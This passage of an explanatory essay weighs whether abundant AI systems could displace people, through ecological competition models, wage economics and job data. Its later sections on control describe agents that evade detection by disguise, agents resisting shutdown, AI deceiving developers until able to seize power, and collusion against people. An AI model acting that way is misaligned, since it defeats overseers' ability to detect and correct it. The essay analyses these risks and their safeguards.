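| 10^20 | 0 | 0 | K1, as if it were alone |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.5 | half of K1 |
| 10^4 | 0.001 | 10 | zero |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | zero |

In the first row, population 2 outnumbers population 1 by roughly the ratio of bacteria to people, and population 1 is unharmed. In the third row, population 2 has a far smaller lead and the overlap is only a tenth of a percent, yet population 1 dies out. With plenty of room, population 1 might grow by 1 percent a year; in this row it would instead shrink by 9 to 10 percent a year and halve every seven or eight years. In the last row, population 1 dies out even though population 2 outnumbers it by only two to one.

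Population 1 can sometimes defend itself if it does affect population 2. When K2 is less than a21 × K1 and K1 is less than a12 × K2, whichever population is established first keeps the other out. People are already established, but in the third row this would protect them only if a21 exceeded 10,000, meaning that each member of population 1 took up as much room as 10,000 members of population 2.

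Bacteria and other prokaryotes coexist with people because most of them live on things that people can't use, in places where people can't live. The small size of each cell doesn't explain it, since together they weigh about 200 gigatonnes, some 500 times as much as people. If they ate human food and needed as much of it per kilogram as people do, a12 × K2 / K1 would be about 500 and people would starve.

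Experiments support the basic idea. In the 1930s, the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in tubes with a fixed daily ration of bacteria. Each species did well alone, but when he grew them together, *P. aurelia* regularly drove out *P. caudatum*. When Gause paired *P. caudatum* with a third species that fed mainly at the bottom of the tube, both survived.

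One population can harm another without competing with it. The plague bacterium, a negligible fraction of the world's bacteria, killed at least a third of Europeans in the fourteenth century by infecting them. Other bacteria help people digest their food, which would make a12 negative. The equations also treat K2 as a fact of nature, but for machines it depends largely on how many their owners want to buy.

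Whether growing numbers of machines could push people aside therefore depends on how much machines and people need the same things, such as electricity, land and paid work. A rise in the number of chips is not by itself evidence that this could happen.

### How bacteria changed the air

Even with zero overlap, one population can endanger another by changing the environment it lives in. Bacteria changed their environment on the largest scale known. The early atmosphere contained almost no oxygen. Cyanobacteria, which use sunlight to make sugar from water and carbon dioxide, released oxygen as waste. It began to build up in the air about 2.4 billion years ago, somewhat earlier than Gould's date of two billion, in what geologists call the Great Oxidation Event.

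They can date it because older rocks contain an unusual mixture of sulphur isotopes (atoms of sulphur with different masses) that forms only when the air has practically no oxygen. The pattern disappears in younger rocks.

Cyanobacteria had probably been releasing oxygen for a long time before that, but dissolved iron and volcanic gases reacted with it as fast as it appeared. The air stays almost free of oxygen as long as these reactions can remove more each year than the bacteria produce. Once production exceeds that limit even slightly, oxygen accumulates. The air can therefore change abruptly even if the bacteria multiply gradually or the volcanoes gradually become less active.

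Oxygen was poisonous to many of the organisms then alive. Microbes leave too few fossils for anyone to count the losses, though some writers call this a mass extinction. Oxygen may also have destroyed much of the methane that kept the planet warm. Severe ice ages occurred around that time, though geologists disagree about the order of events. Organisms that could not tolerate oxygen survived where there was none, in mud, in deep rock and eventually in animals' intestines. Most bacteria in the human colon are of this kind.

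The rise in oxygen was an opportunity for other organisms. A cell gets about 15 times as much usable energy from sugar by burning it with oxygen as by fermenting it. Large, active animals could not live without that extra energy, so people exist partly because of this disastrous pollution.

In the equations, cyanobacteria lowered K1, the number of oxygen-intolerant microbes that the environment could support, without having to compete with them for anything. The cyanobacteria had no intentions or intelligence, and each cell only did what kept it alive. This is the best biological precedent for machines harming people by abundance alone.

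Waste heat gives an idea of how many machines that might take. All the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and adding 1 percent to that would warm the planet nearly as much as all human changes to its heat balance so far. To release that much heat, AI data centres would have to grow 40,000-fold from their late-2025 capacity of about 0.03 terawatts, to more than 300 times the world's present electricity supply. Carbon dioxide from gas-fired power stations would become a problem much sooner, and its effect depends on how people choose to generate the electricity.

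## Competition for work, income and resources

Whether machines displace people economically depends at least as much on costs and wages as on ability. It also depends on niche overlap, as in the competition equations. People and machines overlap most in paid work, and less in their use of electricity and land.

### Why wages can rise first and fall later

Machines have usually raised wages, because a worker with a better tool produces more. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Robin Hanson built a model in which machines raise wages at first but later lower them. He treats the economy as a range of jobs, each worth more when the others are done well. For example, a computer that keeps a shop's accounts makes the sales staff more valuable. Either a person or a computer can do each job, but people's advantage over computers varies by job. While computers are expensive, employers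 use them only where that advantage is smallest. As computers get cheaper, they take over one job after another.

In the simplest version, output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ,

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and M is ordinary computers. Labour includes both people and any machines intelligent enough to replace them. As long as such machines cost too much to build, a worker earns α × Y / L, so wages rise with output per person. Once they are worth building, investors add more until the last one earns only what it costs. A person who does the same work can't charge more than the machine, so wages fall as fast as computer prices.

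Steady growth in this model is

(a + α × h + γ × p) / (1 − β − γ),

where a is the yearly improvement in technology, h is the growth of the human population and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson chooses a = 0.01, h = 0.015, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, and lets computer prices halve every two years, so p = 0.347. The economy then grows by 4.3 percent a year. When machines can replace people, labour's 0.25 moves from α to γ, because investors can now buy labour at computer prices. Growth jumps to 45 percent a year and wages halve every two years. A salary of $40,000 would shrink to $1,250 in ten years, while the economy grew about 90-fold.

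A little demand for work that only people can do would reverse the result. If such work keeps a 5 percent share of output, the economy grows by about 31 percent a year and wages by almost 30 percent. Wages would first fall sharply, because workers' share of output would have dropped from 25 percent to 5, but at that growth rate they would recover in five or six years.

People who own capital do well in either case. If humans keep a constant fraction of capital, their average income can soar while wages collapse, though Hanson's model doesn't cover how unequally they own it. The model also assumes that investors can produce machines instantly, which makes the change look faster than it could be. Hanson cited a projection from past growth, with a median estimate that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. It grew by about 3 percent in 2025.

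### When land stays scarce

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) start with machines that are perfect substitutes for human workers. Output depends on capital and on the total of human and machine labour. Adding one machine worker lowers everyone's wage slightly, and the owners of capital gain exactly what the existing workers lose. If labour receives two thirds of income and the amount of capital stays the same, doubling the workforce by adding machines cuts wages by 21 percent.

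Capital now earns more, so investors build more of it. Once it has doubled too, each worker has as much equipment as before and wages return to their original level. That may take decades, as it does in work by Berg, Buffie and Zanna that Korinek and Stiglitz cite. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (2018), a related paper by the same economists, concludes that automation is good for growth and bad for equality.

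Wages don't recover if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. Suppose that land receives 10 percent of income, capital 30 percent and labour 60 percent. With T for land,

Y = T^0.1 × K^0.3 × L^0.6, and the wage is 0.6 × T^0.1 × K^0.3 × L^(−0.4).

Each time capital and labour both double, the wage falls by about 7 percent. After ten doublings, output and landowners' income are both 512 times as large, but the wage has halved.

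Governments could prevent this loss. Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of land, so they could tax part of the landowners' gains and use the money to compensate every worker without discouraging production. If governments can't make direct transfers, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest shorter patents, which bring prices down sooner but may slow innovation. They don't address whether governments would do any of this.

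If market wages fell below the cost of living, they would also cause unemployment, because workers paid so little couldn't stay healthy enough to do their jobs.

### Wages tied to the price of compute

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist and member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, asks in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) what happens to wages if the argument from scale holds for machines. He assumes that machines with enough compute can do every kind of work, including physical work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

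He divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and academic economics may be supplementary. Any bottleneck work that only people did would hold back everything else and become increasingly valuable until it was worth automating. Genewein and colleagues expect the same pressure to automate any mental tasks that machines can't yet do.

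When machines can do all bottleneck work, output approaches

Y = A × (Q + C),

where Q is the total compute, A is the output from one unit of it, and C is the compute that machines would need to replace all human workers. (This is the simplest case, in which all work is a bottleneck.) To replace one worker, machines need an amount c, measured at the task where replacing her takes the most compute. Her wage is A × c, because employing her frees that much compute for other uses. People in supplementary work may have it to themselves, but they earn less than A × c, since at a higher wage employers would automate the work.

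Output keeps growing with Q while wages level off, so labour's share of income, which is at most C / (Q + C), falls towards zero. If replacing a person takes as much compute as a brain is estimated to use, labour's share is at most half when computers have as much compute as all human brains, and at most 1 percent when they have 100 times as much. At the recent doubling time of 8.7 months, that hundredfold growth would take less than five years.

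Restrepo still concludes that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people do now, they would produce at least their old wages. In a competitive economy they already work where they produce most, so they must earn at least that much outside the zone. The argument covers only total wages, and some workers could lose a great deal. It also fails if the rest of the economy would outbid the zone for the land or energy it needs. Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks the effect would be limited, because AGI would help increase the supply of both.

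This exception explains most of the disagreement between the models. In Restrepo's model, one more unit of compute eventually yields A, however much compute there already is. Hanson assumes diminishing returns to all inputs together, as one would expect if something like land stayed fixed. Each additional machine worker is then worth less than the last, and each person's work is worth less too.

How workers fare during the transition depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, employers automate gradually, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and only the methods are missing, each discovery lets machines take over a task immediately. A worker whose last remaining task is still too hard for machines can earn a large premium and then lose it suddenly. This sudden transition seems more likely if compute grows as fast as the argument from scale requires.

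### Comparative advantage

The usual reply to predictions of falling wages is that people will always have a comparative advantage at something. Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs. He describes an investor who types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary because he makes more money in an hour of deals than in an hour of typing.

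Suppose that in an hour an AI instance can make 100 units of product A or 20 units of product B, while a person can make 1 unit of either. An instance that switches from A to B gives up 5 units of A for each unit of B. A person gives up only 1, so she has a comparative advantage in B even though the instance makes B 20 times as fast. If the number of instances is fixed and all of them are busy making A, buyers will pay her up to 5 units of A for each unit of B, which takes her an hour to make.

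Now suppose that anyone can add an instance for $1 an hour, so nobody has to take one away from making A. A new instance makes 20 units of B for $1, or 5 cents each, so the person can't earn more than 5 cents an hour, even though she still has a comparative advantage in B.

In both cases her hourly wage is at most one twentieth of the value of an hour of an instance, which is Restrepo's rule with c equal to a twentieth of an instance. When instances are scarce, an hour of one might be worth $1,000, and she could earn $50. When an hour costs $1, her 5 cents still buys 5 units of A, because A now costs a cent. But it doesn't buy a meal unless machines have made food cheaper by as much, and growing food takes land.

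Smith argues that using AI for anything but its most valuable work will stay expensive even as compute becomes more plentiful, because the more AI produces, the richer society becomes and the more it will pay for that work. This is true only while builders can't keep up with demand. Once they can, they add instances until an hour of an instance's work earns no more than it costs them.

In a 2026 introduction to the essay, Smith stresses that his argument needs a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people, and he supports laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land. The original essay suggests the market might provide a limit, since the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But each generation of factories makes much more powerful chips, and computing per dollar has still grown about fivefold every four years.

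His critics mostly dispute the theory's assumptions. Steve Newman argues in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that the theory relies on simplifications that fail far from the conditions economists developed it for. A blunter reply in the forum discussion *On comparative advantage and AGI* is that comparative advantage nearly always applies, but wages can go to zero anyway. The 5-cent worker is an example, or close to one.

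The reply from comparative advantage is stronger where customers insist on a person, as spectators at a Go tournament do. Restrepo doubts that many services are like this. He asks whether parents would refuse much better treatment for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. Probably few would, but parents might still pay a person to sit with the child.

Chip prices give a rough idea of what it might cost to replace a worker. An H100 bought for $30,000 and used for five years costs about 69 cents an hour. Electricity, including the chip's share of the building's power, adds 17 cents at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The table converts the total of 86 cents into a ceiling on hourly wages, assuming that suitable software exists and builders can supply as many chips as employers want. The table leaves out the cost of buildings and staff.

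| Compute needed to replace a worker | Wage ceiling now | After ten years of 1.5-fold yearly gains |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 0.4 cents | less than 0.01 cents |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 43 cents | 0.7 cents |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | $43 | about 75 cents |

A hundredfold error in the estimate of a brain's compute changes this ceiling a hundredfold, though it shifts the date when computers match all brains by only about five years. At the highest estimate, most of the world's workers would still be cheaper than machines. That might not last long, because if better algorithms and hardware together cut the cost fourfold a year, the $43 would fall to about 4 cents in five years, unless the work came to require much larger models.

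### Horses after the engine

The first railways increased demand for horses, because goods still had to get to and from the stations, and horse numbers kept rising for decades. Then cars, lorries and tractors began to do the horses' work. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. This is Hanson's pattern, in which machines first complement workers and later replace them.

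Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things. Smith explains that they needed urban land for stables and people's time for their care, and that both became more profitable in other uses. Feed wasn't the main problem, since calories became cheaper. Owners stopped breeding horses once the animals cost more to keep than they earned.

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own the machines that replace them. Someone with shares in a company that uses AI may gain more from the shares than she loses in wages. However, the poorer half of humanity owns only about 2 percent of the world's wealth, and most of those people live on what they earn. Korinek and Stiglitz mention a proposal to give workers shares in companies so that their incomes rise with those of shareholders. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the income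 from it. Either policy would work best if governments adopted it while wages were still high, because workers could then bargain for good terms.

Unlike horses, people can also vote for taxes on profits, land or compute, though they may lose political influence once nobody needs their work.

Companies' need for customers doesn't protect people's wages. All output is somebody's income, and the owners of machines can spend theirs on more chips and power stations. Bakers would lose sales while makers of cooling equipment prospered. Each company also gains by cutting its own wage bill, even if all companies together would do better with well-paid customers. Customers do, however, create demand for whatever they prefer to buy from other people.

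Income from shares or taxes wouldn't replace everything a job provides. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, whereas in his model hardly anyone would notice. Duvenaud, interviewed by Gates, also expects that people would miss being useful, since even a street cleaner now helps to run civilisation. Korinek and Stiglitz are less worried, because most people manage to live meaningful lives after they retire.

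### Electricity and land

Even if people didn't need wages, they would still need food, heating and somewhere to live. Korinek and Stiglitz describe how AI systems that owned property could price people out of all three. The technology for turning energy and silicon into more AI improves quickly, while the amount of food and housing needed to raise a person hardly falls. At first people would benefit from trading with the machines. But as the machines multiplied, they would bid up the price of anything in fixed supply until many people decided they couldn't afford children, so the human population could decline without anyone starving.

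People own most land today, so they would gain from higher prices if they kept it. But they may be less patient than machines and sell too early. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore consider limiting people's right to sell land to AI systems and giving people permanent rights to a supply of energy. These measures would create something like a human reservation and would work only if the machines respected the law.

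Human owners of AI could price other people out in much the same way. Smith compares this to farming companies that use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. If the price of electricity doubled from ten cents a kilowatt-hour, running an H100 chip would cost only about 20 percent more per hour, because most of the cost is the chip itself, while a household's electricity bill would double. Owners of AI chips can therefore keep buying electricity at prices that force others to cut back.

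Demand from data centres has begun to affect electricity bills. In the market that serves Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 American states, the yearly cost of keeping enough power stations available rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion for 2025–26. The market's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that to existing and forecast data centres. High prices encourage companies to build power stations, so a shortage may pass, but new supply takes years to connect.

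Land is much less of a problem for now. A solar farm yields roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, matching it with computers at 2025 efficiency takes 870 watts, or about 87 square metres of solar farm. That is less than a twentieth of the world's cropland per person, which is about 1,900 square metres. Matching all human brains would take an area slightly smaller than Chile, and much of it could be desert.

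In the competition equations, even an overlap as small as one twentieth matters if the number of machines grows enough. With 20 such machines per person, the solar farms powering them would cover as much land as all the world's cropland and produce about 40 times as much electricity as the world uses now, so governments would have plenty of warning.

### What has happened to jobs so far

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

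The gap is relative, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of these jobs disappeared. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10 percent, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by 11 percent. If it had grown by 23 percent, the exposed occupations would have lost no jobs.

The effect has grown since the first version of the study. Derek Thompson reports in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that data up to mid-2025 showed a 13 percent decline for young workers in highly exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022.

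That starting date casts doubt on AI as the cause, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022 and few companies could have reorganised around it within weeks. Economists at Google blamed interest rates for the decline, Fortune (2026) reports, and the American central bank had been raising them since March of that year. Higher rates make companies cut back on investment and hiring, and new entrants suffer most when hiring stops. But the central bank began lowering rates in September 2024, and the gap kept widening beyond the following summer.

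Remote work is another possible cause. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home, and beginners learn less when their colleagues aren't in the room, so employers might prefer experienced staff. That would produce the same difference between age groups. The first version of the Stanford study still found the decline after leaving out occupations suited to remote work. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because employers can change how they train people even in jobs that nobody does entirely from home.

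Studies of AI's effect on employment usually rank occupations by their exposure to AI and then compare employment trends, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains. These studies can miss an effect that reaches all occupations at once, and they may attribute to AI a change caused by something else the exposed occupations have in common. Total employment figures are also inconclusive. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes the changes in total employment as small, partly because young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce.

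Losses may have been limited because AI speeds up some parts of a job much more than others. Writing code, for example, is only part of producing software. Somebody also has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. In Restrepo's terms, these tasks are still bottlenecks, and employers have reason to keep paying the people who do them.

Steady employment in 2026 is weak evidence about long-run wages, because wages also rise in Hanson's model while computers do only a small share of jobs. A clearer warning would be if the pay of experienced workers in some occupation fell along with the price of the compute that can replace them.

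## From greater numbers to control

A fall in experienced workers' pay would not show that machines had gained the power to overrule people. People who expect machines to gain this power usually argue that the more able party ends up in charge.

### What a small advantage can do

The forum post *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* states this reason most plainly. It defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens even when others resist, and concludes that anyone who builds something more intelligent than all people gives up control to it. The conclusion is true under that definition but uninformative, because nobody could call a system more intelligent than people until it had already prevailed over them.

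The post also contains an argument that doesn't depend on the definition. An AI only has to make slightly better decisions than its opponents, because small advantages multiply. In the video game Dota 2, every extra 1,500 rating points a player has roughly triples the odds that their team will win. An average player has about 2,000 points and the best have about 14,000, so a top player would give an otherwise average team odds of about 3^8, or 6,561, to one.

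However, both teams start a game of Dota 2 with the same resources. Suppose instead that an AI and humanity own 200 units of resources between them and bet one unit at a time until one side has everything. The AI wins each bet with probability p = 0.51. If it starts with i units, its chance of taking everything is

(1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^200), where q = 1 − p = 0.49.

This chance is 98 percent with 100 units, 33 percent with 10, and 4 percent with one, and an AI that owns nothing cannot play. A slight advantage is therefore almost decisive between equals but helps a newcomer little. But numbers can make up for a weak start. If a hundred newcomers try one after another, each with a single unit against opponents who have recovered from the previous attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 98 percent. However, real opponents would learn from failed attempts, and copies of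 one model would tend to fail in the same way.

Duvenaud told Gates that primates produced something very slightly smarter than themselves, with very slightly different aims, and now nothing a monkey does affects the future of monkeys. People may build them a nice zoo or use their jungle for something else, and no monkey can give a speech that changes anyone's mind. He expects most of humanity to end up in the same position.

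Early humans were few, so they gained control over other primates through ability rather than numbers. About 60 percent of primate species now face extinction, mainly because people clear forests for farming, and nobody had to decide to get rid of them. Rhesus macaques, however, do well in Indian cities. A species that loses control can still thrive, but its fate depends on how others choose to use the land.

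One weakness in the comparison is that monkeys never chose which apes would have descendants, whereas AI developers choose which models to train, copy and delete. People would end up like monkeys only if developers lost that choice or made it badly.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Competition could do that, according to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others.

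AI systems seem to meet all three conditions. Models vary because companies adapt them to different jobs. New models resemble old ones because developers build them from old ones or, when starting from scratch, reuse data and training methods. Customers drop the models that do badly, and rivals imitate the ones that do well. Hendrycks compares this to the history of web browsers, in which Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and based its successor on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

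The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary biology, gives the size of the effect. Let z be a trait and w the number of copies an individual leaves. If copies keep the trait unchanged, its average changes in one generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average number of copies. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. For example, let z be 1 for an agent that breaks the law when it can get away with it and 0 for one that never does. There are five agents of each kind, and the lawbreakers leave three copies each while the others leave two. The covariance is 0.25 and the average number of copies is 2.5, so the lawbreakers' share rises by 0.1, from 50 to 60 percent.

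Hendrycks expects the covariance to be positive for many traits that are bad for people. An agent told to avoid getting caught has all the options of an agent that must obey the law, plus others that may be profitable. Agents that are closely tied into a company's daily work are harder to switch off than others, so more of them will remain in use. Seeming useful helps a model spread as much as being useful does. Companies and states that hold back for safety's sake may lose to those that don't. In Hendrycks's example, leaders at war who would certainly be defeated without autonomous weapons might well accept a 10 percent chance of losing control of them.

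He calls all of these traits selfish, meaning that a system with them spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An AI that automates a clerk's job is selfish in this sense, and so is a payroll program. With such a broad definition, the argument is almost sure to be right, because cheap and capable products do spread. But narrower traits, such as deceiving supervisors or resisting shutdown, are the ones that put people's control at risk, and Lewontin's conditions alone don't show that those will spread.

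Evolution has also produced cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that people would benefit from it. Animals return favours while each has something to offer, and AI systems may have as little reason to bargain with people as people have to bargain with ravens. Animals also make sacrifices for relatives because they share genes, but AI systems have much more in common with each other than with people.

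### Dogs, foxes and weeds

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that selection by people with foresight works differently from selection in the wild. They compare the development of AI to domestication. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and AI developers can favour docile systems in the same way. Boudry thinks that even a highly competitive AI race is unlikely to produce selfish systems, according to *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, the Foresight Institute's summary of a talk he gave.

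This reply concerns the sign of the covariance, which depends on what the people doing the copying reward. Suppose that lawbreaking agents multiply faster than others by a factor of 1 + s in each generation, but that their owners detect and delete a fraction d of them. The lawbreakers' share grows only if

(1 + s) × (1 − d) > 1.

If s is 0.02, owners can stop lawbreakers by catching one in fifty in every generation. In the earlier example, where s is 0.5, they would have to catch more than a third.

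Selective breeding can change behaviour quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes on a fur farm, using only the tamest in each generation. After ten generations, nearly a fifth of the pups sought out people and behaved much like dogs.

But a capable AI system, unlike a fox, might work out that somebody is testing it. Hendrycks recalls that Volkswagen fitted cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests and let them pollute on the road. Farmers have had similar trouble with barnyard grass. For centuries they weeded rice fields by hand and pulled up the grass they could recognise, so the plants that survived to produce seed were those that looked like rice, and the weeds became better disguised. A disguise lowers d, and if d falls close to zero, even a tiny advantage is enough for a trait to spread.

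Hendrycks also argues that developers have less freedom than dog breeders. A company that rejects a profitable but unscrupulous agent may lose business to one that accepts it, so in practice competition determines which agents are adopted. He therefore sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection here. That goes too far, because courts, regulators and cautious customers are also part of the competitive environment. If deceptive agents lead to lawsuits, companies have a commercial incentive to avoid them. The strength of this incentive depends on how often people detect the deception and how large the penalties are, and governments can influence both.

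Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry finds it strange that people worried about AI have paid so little attention to evolution, which is known to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. Most of these people instead argue that self-preservation and power help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently intelligent system will seek them. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry thinks this argument makes contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected.

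Even if AI systems were successfully domesticated, most people would still have a problem. A well-trained guard dog obeys its owner and bites other people. Similarly, if AI systems are perfectly obedient, whoever can give them orders has control.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its user asked. They argue that the economy, culture and the state now serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

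In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Farmers, shippers and cafés provide coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. Strikes are effective because that work is needed. If wages shrink to a tiny share of income, as in some of the models in the last section, producers will serve whoever receives the rest. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder case relative disempowerment, in which people are richer than today but have a say in less and less of what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities.

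Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital, such as shares, doesn't preserve power when technology changes fast. England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost their dominance over several generations and many of them stayed rich, which makes the example less frightening.

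Beliefs and customs have always needed people to carry them. A belief that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with that community, which limited the harm it could do. That limit would not apply to an ideology that AI systems wrote, spread and acted on among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues see a small precedent in Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users published their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, another company's model, takes on the same character after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their models to suppress it, so people could still correct machine culture they disliked.

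States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave governments a reason to educate people and extend their rights. Even dictators depend on police who might refuse an order. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, give some idea of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. They can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and give less attention to everyone else. If AI systems produced most of a country's taxable income and staffed its police and army, its government would need its citizens even less, and revolt would become much harder.

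Norway is a rentier state too, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Pensioners are another counterexample, because most do no paid work and rich countries still spend very large sums on them. Votes can evidently protect people whom the economy doesn't need. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and the officials and judges who administer their pensions are people too. In Norway, people still do almost all the work outside the oil industry, and much of the work in it. No country has yet tested whether votes are enough when hardly anyone's work is needed.

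Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another only moves the problem from one to another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, people would depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them. Companies could also spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

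Governments could limit what AI systems may own, require human oversight of critical decisions and tax the income AI produces. Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures, at best, to delay humans' loss of control. Each measure would reduce profits somewhat, so companies will look for ways around it, and countries that reject the measures may grow faster than those that adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the loss of control.

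### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in this story hardly react to what is happening to them. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the loss of influence worse. He expects people who are losing their incomes and influence to organise, and their opposition to change how AI spreads. He borrows a metaphor from Roland's book *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

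Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. In the same way, the prospect of superintelligence could cause a political upheaval before anyone has built it. He calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

Events in 2026 partly support him. Some of the resistance he finds missing did appear, in proposed local bans on new data centres in the United States and training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. But data centres are visible targets, and the pauses followed specific incidents. A slow transfer of decisions to machines gives opponents no single event to organise around. Duvenaud told Gates that by the time people realised what was happening, switching the systems off might be economically devastating, and those with a stake in them would marginalise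 anyone who suggested it.

Jedlička thinks resistance makes the future harder to predict, and that the conflict over AI could itself be among the worst disruptions. He doesn't claim that resistance would succeed.

### A takeover, and whether machines are one side

Discussions of AI catastrophe more often concern a faster route, in which AI systems with their own goals deceive their developers until the systems are strong enough to seize power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, with no one agent causing a single decisive event.

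The two routes call for different precautions. Reliably obedient AI systems would prevent a takeover, which requires systems that disobey. Gradual disempowerment could happen even with obedient systems, which might speed it up because people would trust them with more. It should be visible years ahead in people's incomes and in who makes decisions, whereas a takeover by deceptive systems might come while both still looked normal.

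AI systems would also have to act together to take over, unless one of them was stronger than everyone else. They have no common aim, since they belong to competing companies and hostile states, and a system that guards a bank's computers works against one that tries to break in. Hendrycks points out that selfishness in his sense need not lead to collusion, because a system that spreads by beating its rivals also competes with other AI systems. He suggests that groups of cooperating AI systems could restrain any that tried to dominate, as groups of people have often restrained would-be tyrants. This would work only if no system was stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if the cooperating systems colluded against people.

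Copies of the same model are more likely to act together as one side, because they share weights and their owner often gives them a common task. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that one company's agents can act together in ways the company never intended, but not that those agents shared a lasting aim or would have joined forces with another company's agents.

People are not one side either, and a small group can exploit their divisions, as the British did in conquering India. The East India Company was a trading company whose British staff were always a tiny minority there. It allied itself with some Indian rulers against others. It defeated the Mughal emperor, who in 1765 granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The taxes paid for an army that by the early nineteenth century had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. An AI system, or a small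 group of people who owned many such systems, could similarly gain power by paying some people and making deals with others, without ever facing humanity as a whole.

### Access, legal standing and slow adoption

The Company needed permission to trade and then to tax before it could rule. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also emphasize permission in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People have gained enormous power over nature through tools and institutions, although their brains have hardly changed. Similarly, an AI system's power depends on what people connect it to and let it do.

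Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen slowly. Factory owners took about 40 years to get much benefit from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories around them. Hospitals and courts will be slower than software companies to rely on AI, because mistakes there are more serious and the law restricts what they may do. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of instructing AI systems and checking their work. They think people can control even very capable systems with familiar methods, such as giving each system only the permissions its task requires, monitoring it and cutting it off automatically when something goes wrong. They also doubt that a company would give a system great responsibility before the system had proved reliable with less.

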